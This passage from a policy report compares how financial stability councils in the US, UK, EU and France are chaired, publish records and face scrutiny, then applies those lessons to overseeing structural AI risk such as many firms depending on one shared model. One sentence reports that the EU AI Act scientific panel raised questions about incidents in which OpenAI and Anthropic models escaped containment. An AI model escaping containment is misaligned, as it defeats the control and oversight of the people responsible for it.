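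The French record gives only limited support for ministerial chairs, because Le Maire chaired the council but could not change its rules without a proposal from the governor. The governor, in turn, needs the votes of other members to turn a proposal into a rule.

India's experience points to a more mundane weakness of having a minister as chair, which is that ministers are busy. The finance minister chairs its Financial Stability and Development Council, which met in the autumn of 2026 for the first time since June 2025. Financial Express' *Digital upgrade of financial sector to onboard NRIs, FPIs* reports that the minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, asked for more frequent meetings on a fixed schedule. The agenda also went well beyond systemic risk, to digital identity checks and unclaimed bank deposits. US law prevents long gaps between meetings by requiring FSOC to meet at least quarterly.

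### How the UK Treasury influences the FPC

The Treasury's representative on the FPC has no vote, but the government chooses nearly all the voting members. The Chancellor appoints the five external members, and the Treasury appoints the chief executive of the FCA. The Crown appoints the Governor and the four deputy governors on the government's advice. The Governor chooses the one remaining member after consulting the Chancellor. Fixed terms prevent a new Chancellor from replacing the whole committee at once.

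Remit letters are a more visible form of influence. In HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2024), Chancellor Rachel Reeves asked the FPC to identify ways for the financial system to contribute more to growth without undermining stability. This required the committee to look for obstacles to growth across the financial system, as well as consider the economic cost of its own rules.

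In his December 2025 reply to the Chancellor, Bailey set out the FPC's findings. He listed barriers to long-term investment by pension funds and insurers, fast-growing companies' difficulties in raising money, and problems with the adoption of new technology. The committee supported changes to insurance rules meant to help insurers invest £100bn in productive assets over ten years. But Bailey also noted that insurers' exposure to private markets was growing and that those markets had never faced a broad economic downturn at their current size. Promoting investment and protecting financial stability can be compatible if insurers choose long-term assets they can afford to hold, but the committee now has a reason to encourage some of the investment whose risks it must monitor.

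In her next letter, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee*, Reeves called on the UK to "regulate for risk and for growth". She also asked the FPC to find the best balance between resilience, growth and competitiveness in its review of bank capital. Six days later the committee published its lower benchmark for bank capital. The review had been under way since July, so the letter came too late to explain that decision, but members already knew what the government wanted.

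The FPC's reply presented several other loosening measures as support for growth. The Bank of England had moved its main bank stress test from every year to every two years. The FPC had raised the thresholds for extra capital at large domestic lenders by 27%, in line with the economy's growth in cash terms from 2019 to 2024, and had raised the exemption threshold in the mortgage limit for the same reason. These adjustments are defensible, but it is telling that the committee listed them as evidence of its contribution to growth.

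The letters also became more specific about mortgages. In 2024 Reeves wanted to help first-time buyers who struggled to save for a deposit. In 2025 she added people who could not borrow enough. The FPC had loosened the LTI limit by then, so she was partly endorsing its decision. Her successor, John Healey, addressed the LTI rules themselves in the HM Treasury letter of October 2026.

Healey's letter also pressed for the bank capital reforms, and the committee announced the results of its review 29 days later. Sözcü reports that the committee decided against cutting requirements further partly because much lower ones could undermine international standards. Not all of the Chancellor's own policies helped banks to lend. The Business Times' *UK finance minister vows to keep fiscal position stable through economic storms* (2026) reports that he announced a rise of 3 percentage points in the surcharge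 on banks on the day of his letter. A higher tax leaves banks with less profit from which to build capital, so a finance minister's need for revenue can conflict with the ministry's other aims.

A remit letter can also add to the risks the committee considers. In 2024 and 2025 Reeves asked the FPC to consider the widespread adoption of AI. The Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) notes that Healey added the most advanced AI models, AI agents and the borrowing that finances AI investment. Climate risk moved from first to last in the list of stability concerns between 2024 and 2025, but stayed in the remit all three years. The FPC was still publishing analysis of climate risk in December 2025, three months after FSOC closed its climate committees.

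The public can read the letters and the FPC's replies, but has less access to the private discussions between the Treasury and the Bank. The Governor must meet the Chancellor after each *Financial Stability Report*, and Bailey's reply says a public record appears within six weeks. HM Treasury's *Meeting minutes* (2026) cover a meeting on 26 February but carry a publication date of 16 July, 20 weeks later.

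### Does the chair matter apart from the powers?

Comparing the four councils suggests that whether a council takes binding action depends more on its powers than on who chairs it. The FPC, chaired by a central banker, and the French council, chaired by a minister, can both impose requirements or order a regulator to do so, and both have used those powers. FSOC and the ESRB also have different kinds of chair, but neither can write rules for firms. Four bodies are too few to settle the question, and France's rule about proposals complicates the comparison.

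Putting the Federal Reserve's chair in charge of FSOC would not give the council the power to write a mortgage rule. It might make the council's priorities steadier, because the chair's four-year term does not coincide with the President's. But the President also chooses the heads of the other agencies and tends to pick people who share the administration's views. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could explain much of FSOC's consensus, in which case the Treasury Secretary's role as chair matters less than it appears to. Steps by President Trump and the Supreme Court to curb regulators' independence would further reduce the difference between a council led by the Treasury Secretary and one led by the Fed chair.

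The chair probably matters most on a council that can only persuade, as Geithner's part in the money market fund reforms suggests. If a later Treasury Secretary has no interest in a risk, FSOC has few other ways to get an agency to act on it. The FPC depends less on its chair's interest because the law requires it to make some decisions on a fixed schedule.

A government could also separate the chair's powers. It could let a minister chair the council, as France does, while giving the central bank the right to propose binding measures. It could protect the research budget and require quarterly meetings whoever is in charge. Giving the OFR an independent budget and a permanent director would address the swings in resources more directly than changing FSOC's chair, though the Treasury Secretary could still decide which findings the council discussed.

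## Published records, annual reports and parliamentary scrutiny

Councils that rely on persuasion, as FSOC and the ESRB mostly do, need outsiders to notice when an agency ignores their advice. How much outsiders can notice depends on what each council publishes. The FPC explains its decisions most fully, including decisions to change nothing. FSOC is the most open about individual members' votes and remarks. The ESRB publishes little about its own discussions but more than the other two about how others respond to its recommendations.

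### One meeting of each council

| | FPC, 26 June 2026 | FSOC, 11 December 2025 | ESRB, 25 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | Full record, 11 days later | Short readout, same day | Press release, a week later |
| Later publication | None | Minutes, once the next meeting approves them | None |
| Reasons for decisions | Set out at length | Mostly summaries of staff briefings | Brief |
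| Disagreement | "Some" and "most" members | Named remarks in the open part only | Not shown |

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) gives reasons for leaving the countercyclical capital buffer at 2%. Household and company debt was low, past stress tests suggested that banks could survive a much worse downturn, and banks showed no sign of cutting lending to protect their capital. Someone who thought the buffer should be higher would therefore know which claims to dispute. Publishing these reasons helps counter inaction bias, because decisions to do nothing often go unrecorded.

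The record is vaguer about who disagreed. When the committee discussed loosening the leverage ratio, most members judged the benefits to outweigh the costs, but some thought certain firms important to UK markets would probably need offsetting measures. With 12 voting members, "some" could mean two or five. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, by contrast, publishes how each member votes on interest rates. The FPC has to seek consensus and often holds no vote, but it could still name the members who had doubts.

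The closed part of FSOC's December meeting lasted about 18 minutes and covered the council's work programme and the plan to rewrite its designation guidance. The US Treasury's readout mentioned "potential revisions" to the guidance but did not describe them. The minutes describe the revisions as staff presented them, but note only that members discussed each item afterwards. There may have been little more to report, since the 18 minutes included two briefings and staff had already discussed the plan with the council's Deputies Committee. If so, much of the debate took place in that committee, whose discussions the minutes do not cover.

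The record of the open part attributes remarks to named members. SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that Federal Reserve supervision would impose a "meaningless regulatory framework" on asset managers, insurers and investment funds. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell expressed support for the annual report. The council approves minutes only at its next meeting, so they come out late. It approved those for 10 September 2025 at this meeting, three months later.

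The ESRB's press release is the least detailed of the three. *Outcomes of the 59th General Board meeting* (2025) states that the board agreed risks remained elevated because of geopolitical uncertainty, and announces reports on crypto-assets and artificial intelligence. Readers can learn the board's conclusions, but not whether any members pressed for a stronger response or who they were.

The other two councils also discussed AI in the summer of 2026, which makes it easier to compare what they publish. In its record, the Bank of England said the danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks would depend on how fast the models improved, how far their capabilities spread to malicious users, and how quickly firms strengthened their defences. It also warned that firms could cause outages by rushing to fix software. Eight days after the record was published, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced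 that FSOC had heard about its AI working group and four roundtables with industry, but gave no findings.

### What stays private

If the ESRB keeps a warning confidential, as it is free to do, outsiders cannot check whether the recipient acted on it.

FSOC's chair decides what to remove from the minutes before publication, according to the Congressional Research Service. The council also redacted much of its evidence for releasing AIG and Prudential from designation. SEC commissioners who did not sit on the council reportedly complained in 2014 that they could not attend its closed meetings, and FSOC turned away a member of one of the congressional committees that oversee it.

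FSOC has been more open than the FPC about formal dissent. When it designated MetLife, it published the objections of Roy Woodall, its independent insurance expert, who voted against. The FPC does not usually identify dissenters, though members can explain their views in speeches or to Parliament. The Bank of England can leave information out of the FPC's record if publishing it would be against the public interest.

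### FSOC's annual report and signed statement

Each voting member of FSOC must sign a statement to accompany the annual report. Members can declare that public authorities, including FSOC itself, and private firms are doing everything reasonable to keep the financial system stable. If they do not believe this, they must set out what else should be done.

In the Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2025 report, all nine signatories chose the second option, listing additional actions, and used the same text. They called for fully addressing the report's recommendations, continuing to build systems for monitoring threats, continuing to implement existing laws, and using existing powers to make firms manage their risks well. They did not mention any specific rule or deadline. Congress presumably wanted agency heads either to vouch for the system or to explain what was wrong with it, but this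 statement commits them to very little.

The report has become easier to use. Earlier reports ran to hundreds of pages and covered so many threats that readers could not easily tell which were urgent. The report now separates four priority areas, which come with recommendations, from ten topics that the council only intends to monitor. However, those ten include short-term funding markets, commercial property, investment funds and insurers, and none comes with recommendations.

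Even the recommendations mostly support work already under way. Many of the proposals that a Federal Reserve official presented at the December meeting endorsed existing reforms or encouraged agencies to continue sharing information. One of the clearer new proposals was for Congress to let the Federal Housing Finance Agency examine outside companies that provide services to the firms it regulates. The Congressional Research Service found the same pattern over the years and concluded that the reports had not created a sense of urgency about emerging threats.

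### Interest-rate risk in the 2022 report

FSOC approved its 2022 annual report on 16 December that year, after interest rates had risen sharply. The report mentioned the risk that higher rates posed to banks but did not call for action. Silicon Valley Bank failed 12 weeks later, and Signature Bank and First Republic followed within two months.

Rising interest rates reduce the value of older bonds. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5% a year and the rate on similar new bonds rises to 4%, its market price falls by about 20%. A bank can wait for the bond to mature and get its money back in full, but if depositors leave first, it may have to sell at a loss. Silicon Valley Bank had bought large amounts of long-term bonds, and most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw quickly once they heard about the losses.

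A stronger report would probably not have saved the bank, because the losses already existed by December 2022 and 12 weeks was too short to repair its finances. The Federal Reserve's review later found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it correct them quickly enough. Still, if FSOC had asked regulators to prioritize banks with large bond losses and many uninsured deposits, supervisors would have had a reason to hurry, and Congress could have asked what they had done.

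The FPC's fuller reports did not prevent a similar failure in Britain. In 2018 the committee identified the risk from pension funds' liability-driven investment strategies, but mainly asked for better monitoring. When bond prices fell in September 2022, the Bank of England bought £19.3bn of bonds to stop forced sales by the funds behind these strategies. The FPC recommended minimum levels of resilience for these funds only after the crisis.

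### Questions from legislators

US law requires the Treasury Secretary to testify before a House and a Senate committee when FSOC publishes its annual report, and the director of the Office of Financial Research to testify separately each year. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requested testimony from the Secretary only some of the time between 2011 and 2024, and rarely from the director. If a member agency has told Congress that efforts to control systemic risk are deficient, the Secretary must respond at the hearing, so Congress loses its scheduled opportunity to get that response if it doesn't hold one.

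The British system depends less on a single annual event. The FPC publishes a *Financial Stability Report* twice a year, which, according to the Bank of England, sets out the committee's view of stability and what it is doing about risks. The House of Commons Treasury Committee questions the Governor and other FPC members about these reports in public. It also interviews new external members but cannot veto their appointment. MPs can ask individual members whether they agreed with a decision, which partly makes up for the lack of names in the FPC's records.

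The Chancellor's meetings with the Governor provide much weaker scrutiny. HM Treasury's note of the February 2026 meeting missed its six-week deadline by about 14 weeks. The previous published note, on a meeting in September 2025, was also late, taking eight weeks.

Both notes record, in identical words, that the Chancellor "noted the report's release and its assessment of potential risks to financial stability". Neither shows much of what the Chancellor thought of the assessment. The February note mostly repeats judgements that had been public since 2 December in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025). By the time the Treasury published it, war in the Middle East had changed the outlook and the FPC had issued a new record. The delay therefore did little practical harm, mainly because the note contained so little. The delay also suggests that a publication deadline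 has limited force if missing it has no obvious consequence.

The ESRB's chair must attend a public hearing in the European Parliament every year, and additional hearings during widespread financial distress. The chair must also hold confidential talks at least twice a year with the chair and vice-chairs of the Parliament's economic committee. These talks let a few legislators ask about risks that would be dangerous to discuss in public. However, the legislators cannot easily use what they learn to put public pressure on a government, and such pressure is the ESRB's main way of getting results.

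### Keeping track of recommendations

The ESRB has the most thorough system for following up its recommendations, despite the flaws in its compliance grades. The FPC, which has fewer to track, lists outstanding and recently completed recommendations in its stability reports.

The FPC's recommendations are also easier to check because they are often specific. The Bank of England's *Record of Financial Policy Committee Meetings held on 17 and 25 June* (2014), published six days after the second meeting, named the regulators that had to impose the mortgage limit and gave the exact figure, so anyone could check in October whether they had done so. It is much harder to tell whether an agency has followed FSOC's advice to continue monitoring a market.

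In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that, for each recommendation in its annual report, FSOC name the agency responsible and set a timetable. It also called for better records of the council's closed meetings. FSOC revised its transparency policy in 2014, but the minutes for December 2025 still reduce members' closed discussions to a sentence per item. The inspectors general provide an outside check on FSOC, and their 2026 audit revealed the long gap in meetings of its designation committee.

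### Does publicity change behaviour?

No study seems to test directly whether publishing more makes these three councils act sooner. The nearest evidence comes from a 2012 IMF working paper in which Martin Čihák and colleagues examined central banks' financial stability reports from many countries. They found no strong link between publishing a report and financial stability, although better reports tended to go with greater stability. That could be because careful central banks both write better reports and supervise banks better.

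The evidence on whether publishing records reduces candour comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings existed. The Federal Reserve then began publishing the transcripts with a lag of about five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in the Economic Journal in 2008 that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat reported in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2018 that less experienced members did conform more, but also came better prepared. The three economists judged the overall effect to be positive.

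This is a reason to be cautious about publishing everything members say, but a weaker argument against publishing votes or a short explanation from anyone who disagrees. A council could also wait a year or two before naming dissenters if it worried that markets or politicians would pressure them.

Fear of panic is a better reason for secrecy when the information concerns a single firm. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from the British bank Northern Rock after the BBC reported that the bank had sought emergency support from the Bank of England. Reports on the financial system as a whole seem much less dangerous. Benjamin Born, Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher examined more than 1,000 reports, speeches and interviews by 37 central banks and found that stability reports tended to reduce share price volatility. But central banks choose their words knowing that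 investors will read them, so the study cannot show what would happen if they published their most alarming assessments.

Publicity can also push a council towards loosening requirements. The FPC's public promise to report on overlapping capital requirements gave the Chancellor something specific to press for in his October 2026 letter, published by HM Treasury. Banks' trade bodies read these records closely and press for lower requirements, while the households and businesses that would suffer most in a future crisis have no comparable group following the FPC for them.

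## What the record suggests for bodies overseeing structural AI risk

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from the way many AI systems, firms and institutions interact and depend on one another, rather than from one faulty or misused system. Parts of it closely resemble systemic risk in finance, and several proposals for AI oversight borrow from financial regulation. The AI bodies that existed by late 2026 mostly dealt with one model or one company at a time.

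### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea of structural risk comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They thought the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse was too narrow because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as a system that misbehaved or a person who abused it. They also wanted to know what had made the situation dangerous.

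One example of structural risk is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, which a better vision system would not have removed.

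A risk is structural in this sense if changing one person's or company's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. Dependence between firms is one example. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss AI that makes nuclear missiles easier to find, which could give a frightened government a reason to strike first. Financial councils offer little guidance on nuclear deterrence, but they have a lot of experience with firms that share a weakness.

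Suppose ten payment companies use AI models to check transactions for fraud, and each has a 1% chance each month of a failure that stops its payments. They could use ten separate models that fail independently, or one shared model whose failure stops all ten.

| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of company failures a month | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one company fails | 9.6% | 1% |
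| Chance that all ten fail together | Almost zero | 1% |

A supervisor responsible for one company would see the same 1% risk in both cases. The shared model would even look safer to the public, because most months would pass without trouble. In practice the difference would be smaller, since separate developers often use similar data and methods.

In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned FSOC that firms could make similar decisions because they got the same signal from one underlying model, and that "they may not even know it" (American Banker, *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI*).

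Research on structural AI risks is at an early stage. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) offers a way to diagram AI systems that affect one another, but does not yet offer a formal model for analysing them. It leaves prevention to later work.

### What the financial councils do about AI

All three financial councils have studied AI in finance. As far as the published record shows, none had turned this work into a binding requirement by late November 2026.

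FSOC's AI working group was one of its priority projects in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The council's industry roundtables are partly promotional. The Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* describes their purpose as exploring the most valuable uses of AI and practical ways to expand them safely, with financial stability as one of several topics. Staff also cover AI's effects on labour and capital markets in the council's quarterly monitoring.

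Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) in August to give FSOC specific duties on AI in finance. The Senate sent the bill to its banking committee.

The FPC's April 2025 analysis of AI examined its use in lending, insurance and trading, firms' reliance on a few suppliers, and cyberattacks. One concern was that a flaw in a widely used model could make many firms misjudge the same risk. The ESRB's scientific committee discussed similar issues in a report that December, including supplier concentration and many firms' use of similar models.

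Andrew Bailey has also raised the subject internationally as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. In a letter published in August 2026 (Financial Stability Board, 2026), he called on authorities to support the safe release of advanced models and on financial firms to ensure their critical suppliers could withstand disruption. He also warned that optimism about AI, together with heavy borrowing in bond and share markets, could worsen a fall in the market.

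### Proposals that borrow from finance

In August 2023 the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group proposed "technoprudential" governance. *Technoprudentialism* (2023) compares this to the work of the Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund, which try to find and reduce global financial risks without holding back growth. Eurasia Group wanted the new institutions to operate largely above geopolitics and to include a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. But the Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members, so a copy of it would have the same weakness as the ESRB, and competition between governments over AI would probably make that weakness worse.

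*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) sets out a much more detailed plan. It covers the AI systems that developers use internally, which are often more capable and less regulated than their public products. A government clearing house would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches, then pass them to expert groups that already have response plans. The plan also adapts six features of bank regulation.

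| Feature in finance | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Capital requirements that rise with risk | More testing, audits and isolation for riskier systems |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | "Systemically important" status for leading developers |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly |
| Standard public disclosures | Reports on computing power, safety tests and incidents |
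| Plans for winding up a failing bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Technical staff at central banks | A public unit with its own machine-learning experts |

The controls would depend partly on a score called Effective Compute-at-Risk, which multiplies the computing power used to train a model by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. Suppose two models were trained with the same computing power, *C*, and both have an autonomy of 0.5. If one has a reach of 0.8 and the other 0.1, their scores are 0.4*C* and 0.05*C*. The more widely used model scores eight times as high, so its developer would face stricter controls.

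Another measure counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by the experts' independence and access to the model. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of testing by fully independent experts would count as 1,000 if they could examine the model's internals, but as 200 if they could only send it questions.

Because developers could game these numbers, as banks have done with risk weights, Mehta suggests outside audits and standard tables for scoring models. The autonomy scale is also flawed because it scores each model relative to the most autonomous system so far. If every leading model became twice as autonomous, all their scores would stay the same. The index meant to detect a surge in capabilities relies partly on these scores, so it could miss a surge of this kind. Mehta adds test results to the index, which would help, but an absolute scale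 would be safer.

### AI bodies in late 2026

The EU's AI Office has by far the strongest powers of the main AI bodies, while the British and American ones mostly advise and coordinate.

| Body | What it can do | Closest place on the range of powers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand information, test models, require changes, impose fines, restrict market access | Binding requirements on companies |
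| EU scientific panel | Alert the AI Office to risks | Warning |
| EU AI Board | Advise the Commission and help coordinate member states | Recommendation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and publish findings | Warning |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate agencies and advise the President | Recommendation |

**European Union.** The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15m.

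On 29 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some about safety and others about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers risk fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers, and the office can test a model itself if the answers are not enough.

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. If they suspect that a model poses a serious risk, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". An alert resembles an ESRB warning in that the Commission does not have to act on it. But the AI Office can investigate the developer directly, whereas ESRB warnings go to governments or supervisors that may be reluctant to act. The experts also serve in a personal capacity, so they have less reason than the ESRB's national members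 to be lenient with the authorities they advise.

The AI Act scientific panel was already contributing to investigations before its second regular meeting on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the panel had suggested questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. The panel was still deciding what its first projects should cover.

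The AI Office's powers are less useful against structural risk than they look, because the Act uses "systemic risk" mainly to mean large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer could control those risks well and still have so many customers that an outage would stop much of the economy. That dependence comes from the customers' choices, which the AI Office does not control.

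Restricting access to a model would also be hard once many firms relied on it, because the restriction itself could cause the disruption. The Commission would face a choice like the one governments faced with large banks in 2008. Staffing is another limit. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* says the office was adding another 38 people.

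**United Kingdom.** The AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models and publishes some of its findings. It is not a regulator and cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model. Mehta notes that outside testers, including national institutes like this one, often get less access to models than developers' own staff do.

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with US President Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems worked as intended and to try to stop those systems from hacking others. The accord seems to have no legal force.

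Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose membership would connect the group to FSOC, but other reports do not list him.

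El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the announcement gave the task force no stated authority over companies. Clayton, a former SEC chairman, has cited finance as an example because regulators there developed risk models with the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he could let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, as one option.

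The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in early February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. Such reporting would be a useful start, although a shared dependence may produce no incidents until it causes a large one. The Justice Department announced a related task force on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its purpose as coordinating legal enforcement, protecting American technology from misuse and supporting innovation.

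### One hypothetical finding, three kinds of council

An AI council might discover that the ten payment companies in the earlier example do all use the same model. The obvious remedy would be for each company to keep a backup that can run for several days without that model. The backup would cost money every year and might never be needed, so the companies would object. Whether the council could get the backups built would then depend on its powers.

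**An FSOC-like council** could recommend the backup rule to whichever agency regulates payments. The agency could refuse and explain why, or its head could support the rule but lack a majority of commissioners, as happened at the SEC in 2012. If no agency had authority over the companies, the council would have to ask Congress for a law, and Congress could ignore the request.

The council could instead designate the model's developer for stricter supervision. The real FSOC could not do this, because it can designate only companies whose business is overwhelmingly financial. Even if the council had wider powers, designation could take well over a year, as it did for MetLife, and the developer's new supervisor might never finish its standards. The developer could also sue, and the council might have to estimate the chance of a failure that had never happened. A new administration could then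 end the designation.

**An ESRB-like council** would probably agree that the dependence was dangerous. It could recommend the backup rule to every member state, although the states' authorities would hold most of the votes on the wording. Some countries would adopt the rule. Others might reply that they lacked reliable data on which models companies used, much as Germany did over mortgage limits, and still receive a good grade for their explanation. When the model failed, payments would continue in some countries and stop in others. If the council asked for an EU law instead, the money market reforms suggest a wait of at least four years.

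**An FPC-like council** could order the payments regulator to impose the backup rule if Parliament had already approved that kind of tool. The UK leverage ratio became binding six months after the FPC's direction, and a backup rule might take about as long. Without that approval, the council could only recommend the rule while it waited for the power, possibly for years, as with the UK mortgage limits.

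The FPC-like council would also struggle to address risks outside its regulators' remit. If hospitals and power companies depended on the same model, an order to the payments regulator would not protect them. The council could do little about a foreign developer, just as the FPC could not set liquidity rules for Irish money market funds. It could still require the developer's British customers to have backups, which would be more useful than controlling the developer if the aim was to keep payments running.

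### Objections to the comparison

**Structural AI risk has no agreed indicator.** Critics doubt that a council could know when to act without a measure as established as credit growth or bank capital. But financial indicators can also be unreliable, as the FPC found with the credit-to-GDP gap. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) argues that financial stability policy in general has to rely on limited data about a changing system, and that the causes of instability become visible only in a crisis.

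Mehta proposes publishing an indicator and making officials explain their decisions in relation to it, without binding them to it. Countries are supposed to use the credit gap this way. The approach could also work for dependence on one AI model, which is easier to measure than a model's general level of danger. A regulator could ask companies which models they use for work they cannot stop, then publish the share that rely on the same one. Judging by Gensler's warning, some companies would first have to find out what their suppliers use. A council would therefore need a legal right to collect this information, preferably through a faster process than the ESRB's case-by-case requests.

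The FPC can rely on the PRA, but an AI council in Britain or the United States would have no equivalent regulator of AI developers to direct. The EU has one, the AI Office, but it is new and has a small staff. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the usual obstacle to structural reform within a country is that regulators lack resources and competence.

The objection is weaker for dependence because many of the customers already have regulators. Banking, power and health authorities could each require backups in their own sectors, and a council could coordinate them. UK law already goes further in finance. It lets the Treasury designate outside suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then set rules for the services they provide to financial firms. This approach would do little about competition between developers to release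 models quickly, since that pressure does not come from their customers.

**AI has no ready equivalent of a capital buffer.** Capital can absorb almost any kind of loss, and regulators can measure it in pounds or dollars. Mehta accepts that AI has nothing comparable. "AI capital" is harder to verify, markets do not continually reprice a developer's risk, and no central bank can step in after a dangerous system has spread. He argues that his plan transfers the function of each financial tool rather than its form.

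That answer is only partly convincing. Bank capital absorbs losses after they occur, while most of Mehta's controls are meant to prevent accidents, which makes them more like lending standards than a capital buffer. A tested backup is closer to bank capital, because a company pays for it in good times and uses it in bad ones. But each sector would need its own backup, since one built for payment checks would be useless in a hospital, and no backup would help much if an AI system were actively causing harm.

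The 58-country study linked strong councils to use of the countercyclical buffer but not to tougher lasting requirements. Backups would be a lasting requirement, so a strong council might matter less for getting them adopted.

**AI changes too quickly.** Mehta puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters and credit cycles at years. Even a rule made as quickly as the UK mortgage limit, which took three months, could arrive after companies had moved to another model. A rule that applied to any model above a certain share of the market would not need rewriting each time companies switched. A legislature could also let the council act first in an emergency and seek approval afterwards, as UK law lets the Treasury do when it urgently needs to give the FPC a new tool.

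**A strong council could abuse its powers.** A government might use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities, demand secret access to their models or punish developers that had fallen out of favour. Mehta treats this as a serious limitation of any central body, including the one he proposes. He suggests legal limits on how officials can use the reports, court review, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

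Another safeguard is the ban on FPC directions aimed at a named firm. It would be weaker for AI, because there are so few leading developers that a class of firms could easily contain just one. Rules for the many more companies that use AI would be harder to aim at a political opponent.
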